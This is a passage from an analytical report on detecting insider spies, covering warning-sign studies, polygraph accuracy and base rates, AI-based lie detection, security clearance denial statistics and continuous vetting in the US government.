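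For most warning signs, no one knows how common the sign is among innocent employees. Jaros and colleagues coded 392 variables for their 83 offenders but did not code them for any innocent colleagues. They report that 20 of the 83 (24 percent) had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion or a refused request for leave, that contributed to the decision to steal. If 5 percent of innocent employees have had a similar setback, then among 100,000 employees with one spy, about 5,000 innocent people show the sign, and there is only a 24 percent chance that the spy does. If 24 percent of innocent employees have had one, the sign does not help identify spies. The study's data cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth, and its section on limitations does not mention the problem. The coders also had to judge whether a setback had contributed to the crime, so the same variable could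 not be coded for people who had committed no crime.

Some of the signs are nearly circular. All 83 offenders had broken at least one of the government's guidelines on handling protected information, which is what they were convicted of. Jaros and colleagues acknowledge that by the time such behavior appears, it is probably too late to intervene. Other signs would disproportionately flag particular groups. In 44 cases the offender had foreign relatives, friends or business contacts who might have made the offender easier to exploit, but so do a great many loyal immigrants. Money was the most common motive, but few offenders showed signs of debt, which is what a credit check looks for.

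Personality tests face the same difficulty. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (2019), Baweja, McGrath and colleagues reviewed the research for the Defense Department and interviewed nine experts. They found repeated links between insider attacks and traits such as narcissism, a tendency to anger and poor social skills. They call this evidence "solid", which seems too strong given their own account of it. Much of it comes from individual case studies, researchers often assessed the offenders only after the attacks, and only a small minority of people with these traits ever attack. Baweja and colleagues concluded that screening all applicants would be premature. They suggested first studying more common kinds of workplace misconduct, which would supply enough cases for proper statistics. It would still be unclear whether the traits that predict petty misconduct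 also predict espionage.

Warning signs sometimes precede real offenses. A defense engineer named Rowe committed several security violations and made worrying remarks about Russia. His employer identified him as a potential insider threat and dismissed him, and he later received a prison sentence for attempted espionage, according to the Justice Department. The case doesn't show how many other engineers had several violations and an interest in Russia but never betrayed anything.

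Researchers could count how often each sign appears among innocent people by selecting, for each known offender, several colleagues who held similar jobs at the same time. They would code everyone's files in the same way, without knowing who had offended. This would not show whether spies who escape detection display the signs at all, and they may well not.

### Too few insiders to test a screen on

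Suppose a vendor tries its screen on ten known insiders and it flags eight. The measured sensitivity is 80 percent, but chance strongly affects a result based on only ten cases. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 44 to 97 percent. A screen that catches only 44 percent of insiders would still flag eight or more out of ten in about one of every 40 such tests.

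The vendor would need about 250 insiders to measure a sensitivity of 80 percent to within five percentage points. Herbig found 209 in the whole country over almost seven decades. At the known rate, an organization with 100,000 cleared employees would have one new spy every 28 years.

Innocent people are plentiful, but the required false positive rate is so low that testing it takes a great many of them. If a screen raises no false alarms among 3,750 innocent people, the trial shows only that its false positive rate is probably no higher than 0.08 percent, since a screen with that rate would do equally well about one time in 20. A rate of 0.08 percent would meet the earlier target of one false alarm per real insider if one employee in 1,000 were a spy, but if one in 100,000 were, only 1 percent of flagged people would be guilty. At the known rate of one in a million, a vendor would need an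 error-free trial on 3.75 million innocent people, nearly everyone with a US clearance, to show that half of all flags would be right.

These intervals are also reliable only if the ten insiders are typical, which they are not, because all ten were caught. Nathan Laatsch worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. The FBI began its operation against him in March 2025 after a tip, according to the Justice Department, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026 (McClallen, 2026, *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage*). An employee who knows how the monitoring works is probably harder to detect than the insiders in a test set. Developers often add synthetic cases because real ones are scarce, but the synthetic cases reflect the developers' own ideas of how an insider behaves.

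The false positive rate becomes much easier to measure once a screen is running on a large staff. Almost everyone screened is innocent, so the rate nearly equals the share of people flagged. In the Council's example, the test flags 16.06 percent of all employees and 16 percent of innocent ones. An organization can therefore estimate how many innocent people its screen flags without identifying any spies, but it has no similar way to estimate how many spies the screen misses.

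## What polygraph screening showed

The polygraph has the longest record of any technical method for finding spies among employees. Agencies tested thousands of people, nearly all of them loyal, and the National Research Council then reviewed the evidence on whether it works.

### From questions to a verdict

A polygraph records bodily reactions but cannot detect a lie. An examiner compares the reactions that follow different questions. The National Research Council describes three ways of choosing those questions.

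The oldest polygraph technique mixes questions about the matter under investigation with neutral ones, such as whether today is Monday. Examiners treat stronger reactions to the investigation questions as signs of lying. But an honest person can tell which questions matter, and may react more strongly to them for that reason alone.

The comparison question test is designed to correct for this. The examiner also asks about small misdeeds that many people have committed, such as stealing something minor from work. In theory, an honest employee worries more about those questions than about espionage, which she can truthfully deny, while a spy worries more about espionage. The theory fails if an honest employee fears being falsely accused of spying more than she fears admitting to a minor theft.

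In a concealed information test, the examiner asks a question that only the culprit and the investigators can answer, such as how a burglar got in. The examiner then gives several possible answers and checks whether the person reacts most strongly to the true one. With five equally alarming answers, an innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most to the true one, and a 1 in 3,125 chance of doing so on five questions in a row. Examiners cannot normally use this test for screening, because they have no known event to ask about.

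The Energy Department normally screened its staff with a comparison question test. An examination took about two and a half hours if no problem came up, according to the National Research Council. The examiner first explained the instrument and went through every question with the employee. The examiner then attached sensors to the employee's chest, abdomen, fingers and upper arm and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" Each run through the questions lasted four to seven minutes, and there could be several.

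The examiner and several colleagues then read the charts and reached one of three opinions: "significant response", "no significant response" or "no opinion". A significant response led to more questions or more tests. Typically an examiner tells the person that she seems to have a problem with a certain question and asks her why. If she has misunderstood it, he explains it and tests her again. The result therefore depends on a conversation as well as a measurement, and the examiner's prior suspicions can influence both.

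### What the accuracy studies found

Fifty reports of laboratory studies met the National Research Council's minimum standards. They covered 3,099 examinations of students, military trainees and other volunteers. In a typical study, some of the volunteers had committed a mock crime. The studies were small, and the median sample size across the 52 sets of results was 48 people. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.81 and 0.91.

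The results also varied widely. In studies with a threshold that flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, the tests caught between 43 and 100 percent of liars. The concealed information test did slightly better than the comparison question test, with medians of 0.88 and 0.85, but the difference could be due to chance.

Only seven studies of real cases qualified, with 582 tests in total. Researchers compared charts from police or examiners' files with confessions or other strong evidence. The median index was 0.89, and individual studies ranged from 0.71 to almost 1.0.

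The Council judged that both medians were probably too high, even for investigations of known crimes. One reason is that when researchers use real cases, they can include only those in which they know who was guilty, and the test result affects which cases those are. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph and 70 fail. Police interrogate those 70, and 35 confess. Other evidence later exposes three of the 30 who passed. In the 38 solved cases, 35 suspects had failed, so a researcher would report a sensitivity of 92 percent when the true figure was 70 percent.

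Examiners in real cases also usually know some of the evidence, which can affect how they question the suspect and read the chart. Laboratory tests have better equipment and examiners than tests in ordinary use, and they take place soon after the "crime". The Council compared this with medicine, where new diagnostic tests seldom perform as well in general use as in their first trials.

Polygraph examiners argue that laboratory studies underestimate accuracy because volunteers have little to fear from being caught. This is plausible, since a real spy has more reason to react, but so does an innocent employee whose career is at risk. The Council found only one laboratory study in which the result mattered to the examinees' futures, and it was too small to settle the question.

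### The few studies of screening

The Council discussed seven studies that tried to measure accuracy in screening, four of which met its standards. Reed's study, done for the Defense Department's polygraph institute, had the most favorable results. Examiners asked general security questions of people, some of whom had committed a staged offense. They caught about 85 percent of the guilty and wrongly flagged about 22 percent of the innocent, for an accuracy index of 0.90. On a staff with one spy per 1,000 employees, those rates would flag about 260 innocent people for each spy caught.

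Even that result is too favorable. The guilty participants were told to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so the examiner quickly learned whether he had accused an innocent person. If he had, he could look for another explanation for that person's reaction, and some people with such explanations were left out of the results. Nobody looked for similar reasons to exclude guilty people he had caught. In an earlier mock screening experiment by Barland, Honts and Barger, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty participants.

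In the only study that used real screening, Brownlie, Johnson and Knill examined 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and found an accuracy index of 0.81. The questions were about past convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The result is some evidence that a polygraph can help find applicants who lie about their past, but little evidence about whether it can find spies. The study also did not meet the Council's standards.

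Several experiments found that examiners could often tell a person was lying about something but could not reliably tell which question the lie concerned. This is a serious problem for screening, because examiners follow up a significant response with more questions about that subject. A spy who reacts to the wrong question may admit a small lapse in that area and satisfy the examiner. The Energy Department's program was vulnerable to this error because its examiners cleared people who admitted only minor lapses.

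Accuracy may also differ between groups. Reed mentioned 1,141 examinations from training classes, in which false positives were significantly more common among the 81 truthful Black examinees than among the 320 truthful white ones. There was no research report on those data. Reed did report on a set of 375 tests, which showed no reliable difference. The Council thought the question had barely been studied.

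Some examinees may also be able to defeat the test by deliberately changing their reactions. Laboratory research suggests that this can work under some conditions, but the National Research Council could not determine whether trained examiners would notice. Spies have the strongest motive to learn how to do it, and a foreign service may help them. Nearly all the accuracy figures come from tests of people who had not been trained to change their reactions.

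### What low failure rates imply about missed spies

A "suspicious" threshold catches most spies but, at realistic levels of accuracy, also flags many loyal employees. The National Research Council calculated that, with an accuracy index of 0.80, catching eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would mean flagging 3,616 loyal people. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. It effectively suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years, and the Webster commission reported a "devastating effect on morale".

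With a "friendly" threshold, a polygraph flags few loyal people but misses most spies. The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI appeared to use such a threshold. The Defense Department reported 290 people with significant responses or substantive admissions in 8,784 examinations, or about 3 percent. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the FBI tested 700 of its staff, and less than 1 percent had unresolved results.

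These rates can be used to estimate how many spies such a program would miss. The share of people who fail is nearly the same as the false positive rate, so the bell-curve model can combine it with an assumed accuracy index to give the share of spies who would fail. The Council calculated this for failure rates of 3 and 1 percent, and the same model gives the figures for the Energy Department.

| Program | Share flagged | Spies caught if A = 0.90 | Spies caught if A = 0.80 | Spies caught if A = 0.70 |
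|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, first 2,000 people | 4 percent | 54 percent | 30 percent | 16 percent |
| Defense Department | 3 percent | 48 percent | 25 percent | 14 percent |
| FBI after the Hanssen case | 1 percent | 30 percent | 13 percent | 7 percent |

All three programs would probably have missed most spies. The Defense Department's figure may even be too high, because its 290 cases include people who made admissions but may not have reacted to the questions.

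The Energy Department followed up on the polygraph charts, and none of the 85 people flagged remained under suspicion afterward. It was very likely right to clear all of them. At the known rate of about one active spy per million people with security clearances, the chance that 2,000 employees include even one is about 1 in 500. Because there was probably no spy to catch, the program's record provides almost no evidence that it could have caught one.

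Repeated testing helps less than one might hope. The Council considered what would have happened if Hanssen had taken three such tests during 15 years of spying. If the results were independent, then by the rates in the bottom row he would have had a 66 percent chance of failing at least once with an index of 0.90, but only 34 percent with 0.80 and 20 percent with 0.70. The results would probably not be independent, since someone who stays calm in one test may well stay calm in the next.

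### Admissions, deterrence and belief in the machine

The Congressional Research Service reports two arguments from the polygraph's defenders. One is that the test is accurate. The American Polygraph Association cited 80 research projects with accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. It conceded that most of them concerned specific events, but saw no reason to expect accuracy to drop substantially in screening. The CIA cited classified research, which outsiders could not check.

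The other argument is that the polygraph is useful even if it is not very accurate. People admit things during examinations that they would otherwise hide, and the prospect of a test may discourage an employee from spying or a spy from applying. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that officials deciding clearances at the National Security Agency cared more about such admissions than about test results. In 2000 a House panel called the polygraph an essential part of a broader counterintelligence program but acknowledged that its results were not definitive.

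The National Research Council largely accepted this second argument. It thought the polygraph probably produced admissions and deterred some people, although it had only anecdotes about admissions and little research on deterrence. But it noted that these effects depend on what people believe about the machine. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they think is real. So although a confession is valuable to an investigator, it is not evidence that the charts can separate liars from honest people.

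Relying on this belief is also risky. If research shows that the test is weak and employees hear about it, the test will deter them less. Security officials may share the belief and relax other precautions for anyone who passes. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of the Polygraph* cites such overconfidence as the reason the test spread to uses with even less scientific support. Screening can also deter the wrong people, such as weapons scientists who could work elsewhere and do not want to risk their careers on the test.

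Defenders also stress that the polygraph is only one input among several. That is a good rule if officials give the result the small weight it deserves. Even with the test in the Council's example, an employee who fails is only about five times as likely to be a spy as before the test. The Council found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph adds anything to what officials learn from other methods.

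### The Energy Department cuts back

The Energy Department used polygraphs only for investigations until 1999. That year it began screening about 800 people, after intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories. Congress twice expanded the program, and by 2003 the rules could have covered more than 20,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many laboratory scientists objected that the test had no sound scientific basis.

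Despite the National Research Council's report, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed in April 2003 to keep the department's screening program, arguing that it used the polygraph only to trigger further investigation. The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the department criticized the decision. The department then backed down in stages and issued a much narrower rule in 2006.

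Under the new rule, an employee takes a polygraph if there are signs of undisclosed foreign ties, if another agency requires a test for joint work, or if investigators are looking into a specific incident. The department also kept random tests, which the Council had thought were probably a better deterrent than tests at fixed intervals. The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007. If about 4 percent of them had significant responses, as in the early program, examiners would have roughly 100 cases to resolve, compared with about 850 if they tested 20,000 people. Testing for cause should also raise the base rate among those tested, though random testing does not.

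Other parts of the government moved in the opposite direction. In 2008 the Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening and began hiring outside contractors to run the tests. It also reportedly decided to give troops in Afghanistan handheld lie detectors. Stephen Fienberg, who had led the Council's study, called this "a mockery of what we advocated".

Later research has been more favorable to the polygraph, at least as its supporters present it. *Does the polygraph work*, an article on a pro-polygraph website, cites a 2011 American Polygraph Association review that put accuracy at 85 to 89 percent and a 2021 analysis of many studies that found an index of 0.91. It compares these figures with about 54 percent for people who judge lies unaided. It also argues that research has settled the dispute between laboratory and field studies in favor of field studies.

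Even if all of this is right and also holds for screening, an index of 0.91 would mean about 180 innocent people flagged for each spy caught, assuming that one employee in 1,000 is a spy and the test catches 80 percent of spies. If the test were right 89 percent of the time for both spies and loyal employees, the figure would be about 120. The supporters may therefore be right about accuracy, but that doesn't answer the objection to mass screening.

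### The 2026 leak hunts

In 2026 the Pentagon used polygraphs to find out who was leaking information about weapons stockpiles to journalists. Investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, according to *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026). US officials told CBS News that some of the military's highest-ranking officers and officials also had to take tests (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*).

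The polygraph is better suited to a leak inquiry than to routine screening, but the base rate may still be low. Suppose one of 50 people is the leaker, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90 and catches 80 percent of the guilty. It will flag about eight innocent people, and each person who fails will have about a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. If the leaker is not among the 50, everyone who fails is innocent. If investigators could use access records to narrow the list to five people, including the leaker, each person who failed would be much more likely to be guilty.

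O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, calls the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* and warns about the certainty they seem to convey. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, notes that the tests also show how far the department will go to stop disclosures. Theater may be part of the purpose, since testing 50 people may well discourage others from talking to reporters, whether or not it identifies anyone.

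### Whether AI can read the charts, or the face

Software has scored polygraph charts for decades. In theory, it can use more of the record than a human examiner and weight each part better. By 2003 the government had invested considerably in such programs, but the National Research Council found no proof that they were more accurate than examiners. Developers had picked features that worked on their data, without a theory of why they should indicate lying, and had not tested the programs on enough new people. Polygraph supporters have since claimed that algorithms improve accuracy by removing human error and bias.

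Software gives the same chart the same score each time, but the score can still be wrong. Fear of a false accusation and fear of exposure can produce the same pulse and sweating, and a program cannot tell them apart unless the chart records some difference. For this reason the Council expected only modest gains from better analysis. Modern machine learning may find differences that nobody knew to look for, but developers would need many charts from people whose guilt or innocence they know independently. A model trained on examiners' verdicts will learn to repeat their mistakes, and one trained on confessions will have the same problem as the field studies.

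Other systems analyze a person's speech, voice or face instead of using the polygraph's sensors. The Council reviewed earlier methods of this kind and found none that outperformed the polygraph. Critics of the Pentagon's interest in AI versions argue that scans of speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lack scientific backing and will compound errors (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*).

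Whether errors compound depends partly on how an agency combines the results. Suppose a polygraph and a voice analyzer each catch 80 percent of liars and flag 16 percent of honest people, and their errors are independent. If the agency flags anyone who fails either test, it catches 96 percent of liars but also flags 29 percent of honest people. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since a frightened honest person may have both a racing pulse and a strained voice. No AI lie detectors appear to have a published record of finding spies in a real workforce, so claims about their accuracy in screening rest on other evidence.

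### What carries over to other AI screens

The National Research Council said explicitly that its figures apply to any technique of similar accuracy, which would include an equally accurate AI system that scores log-ins or messages. A buyer can use the method behind the table of missed spies to check a vendor's claims. Under the same bell-curve model, a product that flags only 1 percent of staff would need an accuracy index of about 0.99 to catch 80 percent of insiders. A vendor who promises both few alarms and few missed insiders is therefore claiming a far better test than the polygraph, and should have strong evidence for that claim.

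None of the agencies collected data in a form that would let anyone measure the accuracy of its polygraph program. An AI program could run for years with the same problem unless its operators define in advance what counts as a hit and record what each investigation finds, including when the employee turns out to be innocent.

Some weaknesses are specific to the polygraph. It measures emotion, and the emotions of honest and dishonest people overlap. A system that records which files someone copied provides direct evidence of an act, though the reason still has to be inferred. It does not depend on an examiner's manner or on how an employee interprets a vague question, and researchers can test whether a new version does better on old records. The Council's pessimism about improving the polygraph therefore does not necessarily apply to every AI screen.

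Polygraph programs stayed small because each examination takes an examiner hours, so agencies tested people only every few years. Software can screen everyone every day at little extra expense. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of loyal employees each day, and each day's results were independent, it would flag about 92 percent of them at least once within 250 working days.

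## Clearance decisions and continuous vetting

The clearance system covers far more people than polygraph programs ever did. According to Jamison, about 948,000 employees of US contractors were in continuous vetting in September 2026, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. That puts total enrollment near 3.8 million. At the known rate of one active spy per million cleared people, about four of those enrolled would be spying.

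Unlike polygraph examiners, who infer guilt from a person's pulse, clearance officials mostly work from facts such as unpaid debts, arrests, drug use and relatives abroad. These facts are usually correct, but it is much less certain that they predict betrayal.

### From the questionnaire to a decision

An applicant first fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire about her relatives, foreign contacts, jobs, finances, drug use and arrests. Lying on it can be a crime. According to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, people typically need 3 to 10 days to complete the application. Officials at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) said they find errors in 5 percent of applications, while officials at the US Agency for International Development said 50 percent.

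Investigators then check records and interview people who know her. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA's average time for a high-risk investigation, the kind needed for a Top Secret clearance, recently fell from 157 days to 60. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

An adjudicator then decides whether she is eligible. DCSA is responsible for 85 percent of these decisions across the government, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). Adjudicators follow the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4). The table lists them and shows how many times officials cited each one in two sets of cases from 2017. The counts come from Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, which takes them from a letter to Congress by the Defense Security Service, since merged into DCSA.

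| SEAD-4 guideline | Cited in 486 denials | Cited in 114 suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | not listed | 1 |
| B. Foreign influence | 33 | 6 |
| C. Foreign preference | 23 | 2 |
| D. Sexual behavior | 3 | 8 |
| E. Personal conduct | 102 | 14 |
| F. Financial considerations | 378 | 6 |
| G. Alcohol consumption | 21 | 1 |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | 66 | 14 |
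| I. Psychological conditions | 2 | 11 |
| J. Criminal conduct | 63 | 39 |
| K. Handling protected information | not listed | 6 |
| L. Outside activities | not listed | not listed |
| M. Use of information technology | not listed | 6 |

Some denials cited several guidelines, so the first column adds up to more than 486. Personal conduct includes dishonesty, such as a false answer on the questionnaire.

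Each guideline describes facts that raise a concern and facts that can mitigate it. Large debts count against an applicant, for example, but less so if she lost her job and has since been repaying them. The adjudicator also considers the "whole person", using nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old she was at the time, whether she has changed and whether someone could use it to coerce her. Adverse information does not automatically lead to a denial, but adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so the government does not have to show that she is dangerous.

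Instead of refusing a clearance, DCSA can grant conditional eligibility under five of the guidelines (sexual behavior, finances, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct) if it thinks it can manage the risk. In fiscal 2020 it tested this approach together with automated monitoring of the conditions (DCSA, *FY20 Year in Review*, 2021).

An applicant facing a proposed denial receives a preliminary letter with the reasons. A contractor's employee normally has 20 days to answer, and can send evidence and ask for a hearing before a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. In 2021 the office reviewed 462 appeals, upheld 335 denials and granted eligibility in the other 127, or 27 percent, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022).

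That 27 percent covers only applicants who appealed, so it is not the share of all denials that were wrong. Applicants who did not appeal may have had weaker cases or less money for a lawyer. Some of those who won may also have paid off a debt or stopped drinking after the first decision, so that both decisions were reasonable when officials made them.

### How often agencies deny a clearance

The most recent count that includes the total number of cases comes from DCSA's review of fiscal 2021, as Jones reports it. The agency's adjudicators for the Defense Department closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 (0.22 percent) as denied or revoked. They also sent about 16,380 preliminary letters, equal to 2 percent of the cases, and about 1,744 final letters.

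Not all of the 836,461 cases involved new applicants. In fiscal 2020, 614,101 of the 1,025,005 cases came from initial investigations at the levels used for Secret and Top Secret clearances. The rest included 170,653 reinvestigations at those levels, 106,446 customer service requests, 42,409 incident reports and 29,600 alerts about people who already had clearances. If the mix was the same in 2021 and all 1,810 people were new applicants, the denial rate would have been about 0.36 percent, but some of the 1,810 were existing holders who lost their clearances.

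The number of denials is also uncertain. The Defense Department denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019, according to figures that a lawyer obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and described in ClearanceJobs (2021). Slides from DCSA (2021) for a meeting with contractors list denials and revocations by source, and these add up to 2,529 for contractors alone, more than the 1,810 for the whole department. The agency may have used different periods or definitions. Dividing even the highest of these counts by initial cases only gives a rate of about 1 percent.

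DCSA does not explain its figures for preliminary letters, so Jones warns against concluding from the 16,380 letters and 1,810 denials and revocations that nine out of ten recipients successfully answered the concerns against them. Some recipients will have had their cases decided the next year, and others may have quit. DCSA's slides show 180,800 adjudications for contractors, of which 149,300 were favorable. Most of the other 31,500 fell into categories other than denial, such as "no action" and "loss of jurisdiction". The latter typically means that the person no longer works in the job that required the clearance. An applicant who withdraws after a preliminary letter may therefore never appear in the denial statistics.

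Some intelligence agencies have reported much higher denial rates. In fiscal 2014, the National Security Agency (NSA) denied 9.2 percent, the CIA 6.5 percent and the FBI 0.1 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*. A year later, the rates were 6.1 percent at the NSA, 8.5 percent at the CIA and still 0.1 percent at the FBI.

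The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances, explained that the FBI and the State Department may reject people in an earlier suitability review and do not count them as clearance denials. An applicant with the same record could therefore appear as a denial at one agency and not appear at all at another. The FBI's revocation rate in fiscal 2015 was also 2.0 percent, far higher than its denial rate. For these reasons, the difference in denial rates does not show that the FBI is 90 times more lenient than the NSA.

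Newer denial rates are not public. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counts 964,138 approvals without separating first clearances from renewals, but the government redacted the denial percentages before releasing it. According to Jones, ODNI has published no later edition.

### Why a denial rate is not a false positive rate

To calculate a false positive rate for clearance decisions, someone would have to know which applicants were innocent, and of what.

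Suppose the agency denies a clearance to a man with $80,000 of unpaid debt. The agency is right that he has serious debts, but if it is predicting that he would sell secrets, it is almost certainly wrong. Nobody will find out, because he never gets access to secrets.

The second question has a rough answer for the whole group. About 1 in 140,000 cleared people becomes a known spy over a 20-year career. Suppose the people DCSA turns down are 100 times as likely to do so, which would be a remarkable success for the guidelines. Of the 1,810 people turned down in fiscal 2021, one or two would then have become spies, so more than 99.9 percent of the denials would still be wrong as predictions of espionage. Denial might be defensible as a way of limiting risk, since agencies do not claim that a rejected applicant is a spy, and a single spy can do enormous damage. But the denial rate can't be used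 to judge either purpose, because it would be the same if the guidelines had no connection with espionage.

The grounds for denial give some reason to doubt that the connection is strong. Officials cited finances in 78 percent of the 486 denials and allegiance in none. These cases are not typical of all applicants, since they cover only part of 2017 and only contractors who had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016. But DCSA's 2021 chart of reasons for contractors similarly lists only five categories: criminal conduct, finances, personal conduct, drugs, and alcohol. ClearanceJobs' *Top Causes of Clearance Denial and Revocation in 2022* (2023) describes 943 appeals, and financial cases outnumbered all others combined. Yet few of the 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material had shown signs of debt.

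Debt and drug use may still be good reasons to refuse a clearance. Someone who ignores bills or breaks drug laws may also be careless with documents, and carelessness is far more common than espionage. A study could test this by comparing how often cleared people with and without past debts later mishandle secrets.

The figures for mental health show how much the choice of denominator matters. According to a DCSA fact sheet that Jones cites, the Defense Department's adjudicators took 2,361,717 actions between 2012 and 2018, and 46,985 involved psychological issues. Of those, they denied or revoked eligibility in 12 cases for psychological issues alone and in 380 for psychological issues combined with other concerns, together less than 1 percent. At the Energy Department's hearings office, psychological conditions made up 29 of 202 concerns in fiscal 2023, or 14 percent. That office hears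 only contested cases, and it counts every concern raised, including those the employee overcomes. An employee who saw only the second figure might avoid seeing a therapist for fear of losing a clearance. Screening causes this harm even when it flags nobody, and DCSA has run a campaign to counter the fear.

### People the process cleared by mistake

Interim clearances allow a rough measure of missed cases. Because investigations are slow, officials often grant these clearances after a few quick checks. In the 2017 data, they had granted one to 165 of the 486 people they later turned down. If the final decisions were correct, the quick checks caught the other 321, a sensitivity of 66 percent. In 151 of the 165 missed cases, the applicant had failed to disclose something that the quick checks did not find. The false positive rate can't be calculated because the data do not show how many good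 applicants the quick checks delayed.

These figures measure only how well a quick check predicts a slower one. For espionage, the evidence that the clearance process fails is a list of 37 Americans who held clearances and began spying between 1990 and 2015.

The 37 were not necessarily all mistakes by the adjudicators. Most spies do not seem to have taken their jobs in order to steal, so many had probably done nothing wrong when they were approved. Reinvestigation was supposed to catch people who changed later, and its record is worse. Robert Hanssen began spying from inside the FBI in 1979 and continued, with interruptions, until his arrest in 2001. Anyone who held a Top Secret clearance for that long should have come up for reinvestigation more than once. The sensitivity of the whole process is unknown because nobody can count the people who would have spied but were rejected or deterred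 from applying.

### How continuous vetting produces an alert

Periodic reinvestigation left long gaps in which officials might learn nothing about a cleared employee. Continuous vetting is meant to close those gaps with automated record checks. Agencies usually enroll their people in DCSA's system, Mirador, though some use a similar one run by ODNI.

When a record triggers an alert, DCSA staff check that it belongs to the employee and is serious enough to pursue. They also check whether the agency already knew about it, since cleared people must report many such events themselves. The agency can suspend the employee's access while investigators and adjudicators review the case. Of the 114 suspensions in fiscal 2017, criminal conduct was cited in 39 and finances in only 6, almost the reverse of the pattern for denials. Suspensions are meant to be temporary, but the letter to Congress did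 not give their outcomes.

Continuous vetting works best for events that quickly appear in official records. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reports an official's account of an alert about a warrant for attempted murder, over an incident that had taken place only the day before. DCSA estimated in 2021 that continuous vetting revealed problems 7 years and 1 month before the next reinvestigation would have begun for people with Secret clearances, and 2 years and 7 months before for those with Top Secret clearances.

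DCSA's 2021 slides list 44,000 valid alerts, of which 19,000, or 43 percent, were "actionable". In the Performance Accountability Council's charts, "actionable" means that nobody had previously reported the information, not that officials acted on it. The other 57 percent repeated what the employee or someone else had already disclosed. The slides leave out the alerts that staff rejected as invalid, so they do not give the share of all alerts that proved valid.

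More recently, the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026. According to Jamison, the department rated 92 percent of them low-risk, 6 percent medium-risk and 2 percent high-risk, and a review took 13 days on average. About 10,000 alerts would therefore have been high-risk. These ratings show how seriously officials took the alerts, but not how many led to a suspended or revoked clearance.

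In September 2026, DCSA was still collecting information on how it manages and resolves alerts, and it had had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. The number of its open investigations from alerts had grown from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. There is no public figure for how many people eventually lose their clearance because of an alert, or how many wait months for officials to confirm that nothing is wrong.

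Alerts about arrests are usually accurate, so the system probably has few false positives when it is used to detect arrests. It would have many more if it were used to detect espionage. Suppose that in a given year the checks flag 2 percent of the 3.8 million people enrolled, including one of the four active spies. The spy would be one of about 76,000 people flagged. The alert might well concern a tax debt, and an adjudicator could resolve that question correctly and still send the spy back to work.

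The government plans to extend continuous vetting to staff in low-risk positions during fiscal 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. Most of these staff handle no secrets, so adding them will lower the base rate of espionage among those enrolled. The checks may still find people who should not work for the government.

### What GAO's percentages count

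GAO's 2025 audit compared 305 summary statistics on vetting, such as the number of Secret clearances an agency had started in the quarter, with the agencies' own case records. It found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were missing, together 63 percent of the total. This percentage does not measure how many clearance files contain errors.

The statistics came from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and covered 8 of ODNI's 39 reporting requirements. GAO says the results cannot be generalized to all agencies, although these seven report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances. Of the 118 inaccurate statistics, 60 were off by at least half.

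GAO's figure of 86 percent is narrower still. It means that 36 of 42 statistics about how long the process takes were wrong, and 30 of those 36 errors had a single cause. DCSA was supposed to leave out the slowest tenth of cases and then average each phase over the rest. Instead it left out the slowest tenth separately for each phase, which made the process look faster than it was. For one agency, DCSA reported a first-phase average of 28 days instead of 36. It made this mistake starting in fiscal 2020 and has since corrected the method.

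Errors in the number of completed decisions matter more for estimating a denial rate. That number combines approvals, denials and revocations, and GAO found problems with it at six of the seven agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions for contractors, but its case records showed 142. Its officials said they had included continuous vetting decisions, which ODNI's instructions exclude. For the same number of denials, the denial rate based on 839 decisions would be about one sixth of the rate based on 142.

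The data on alerts were worse. GAO could check six agencies' figures for the average time to adjudicate an alert, and found two inaccurate and four missing. Six of seven agencies gave no figure for how long they took to remove someone's access after a confirmed alert that indicated an imminent threat. DCSA, the main agency responsible, could not give one because its computer systems did not record that time.

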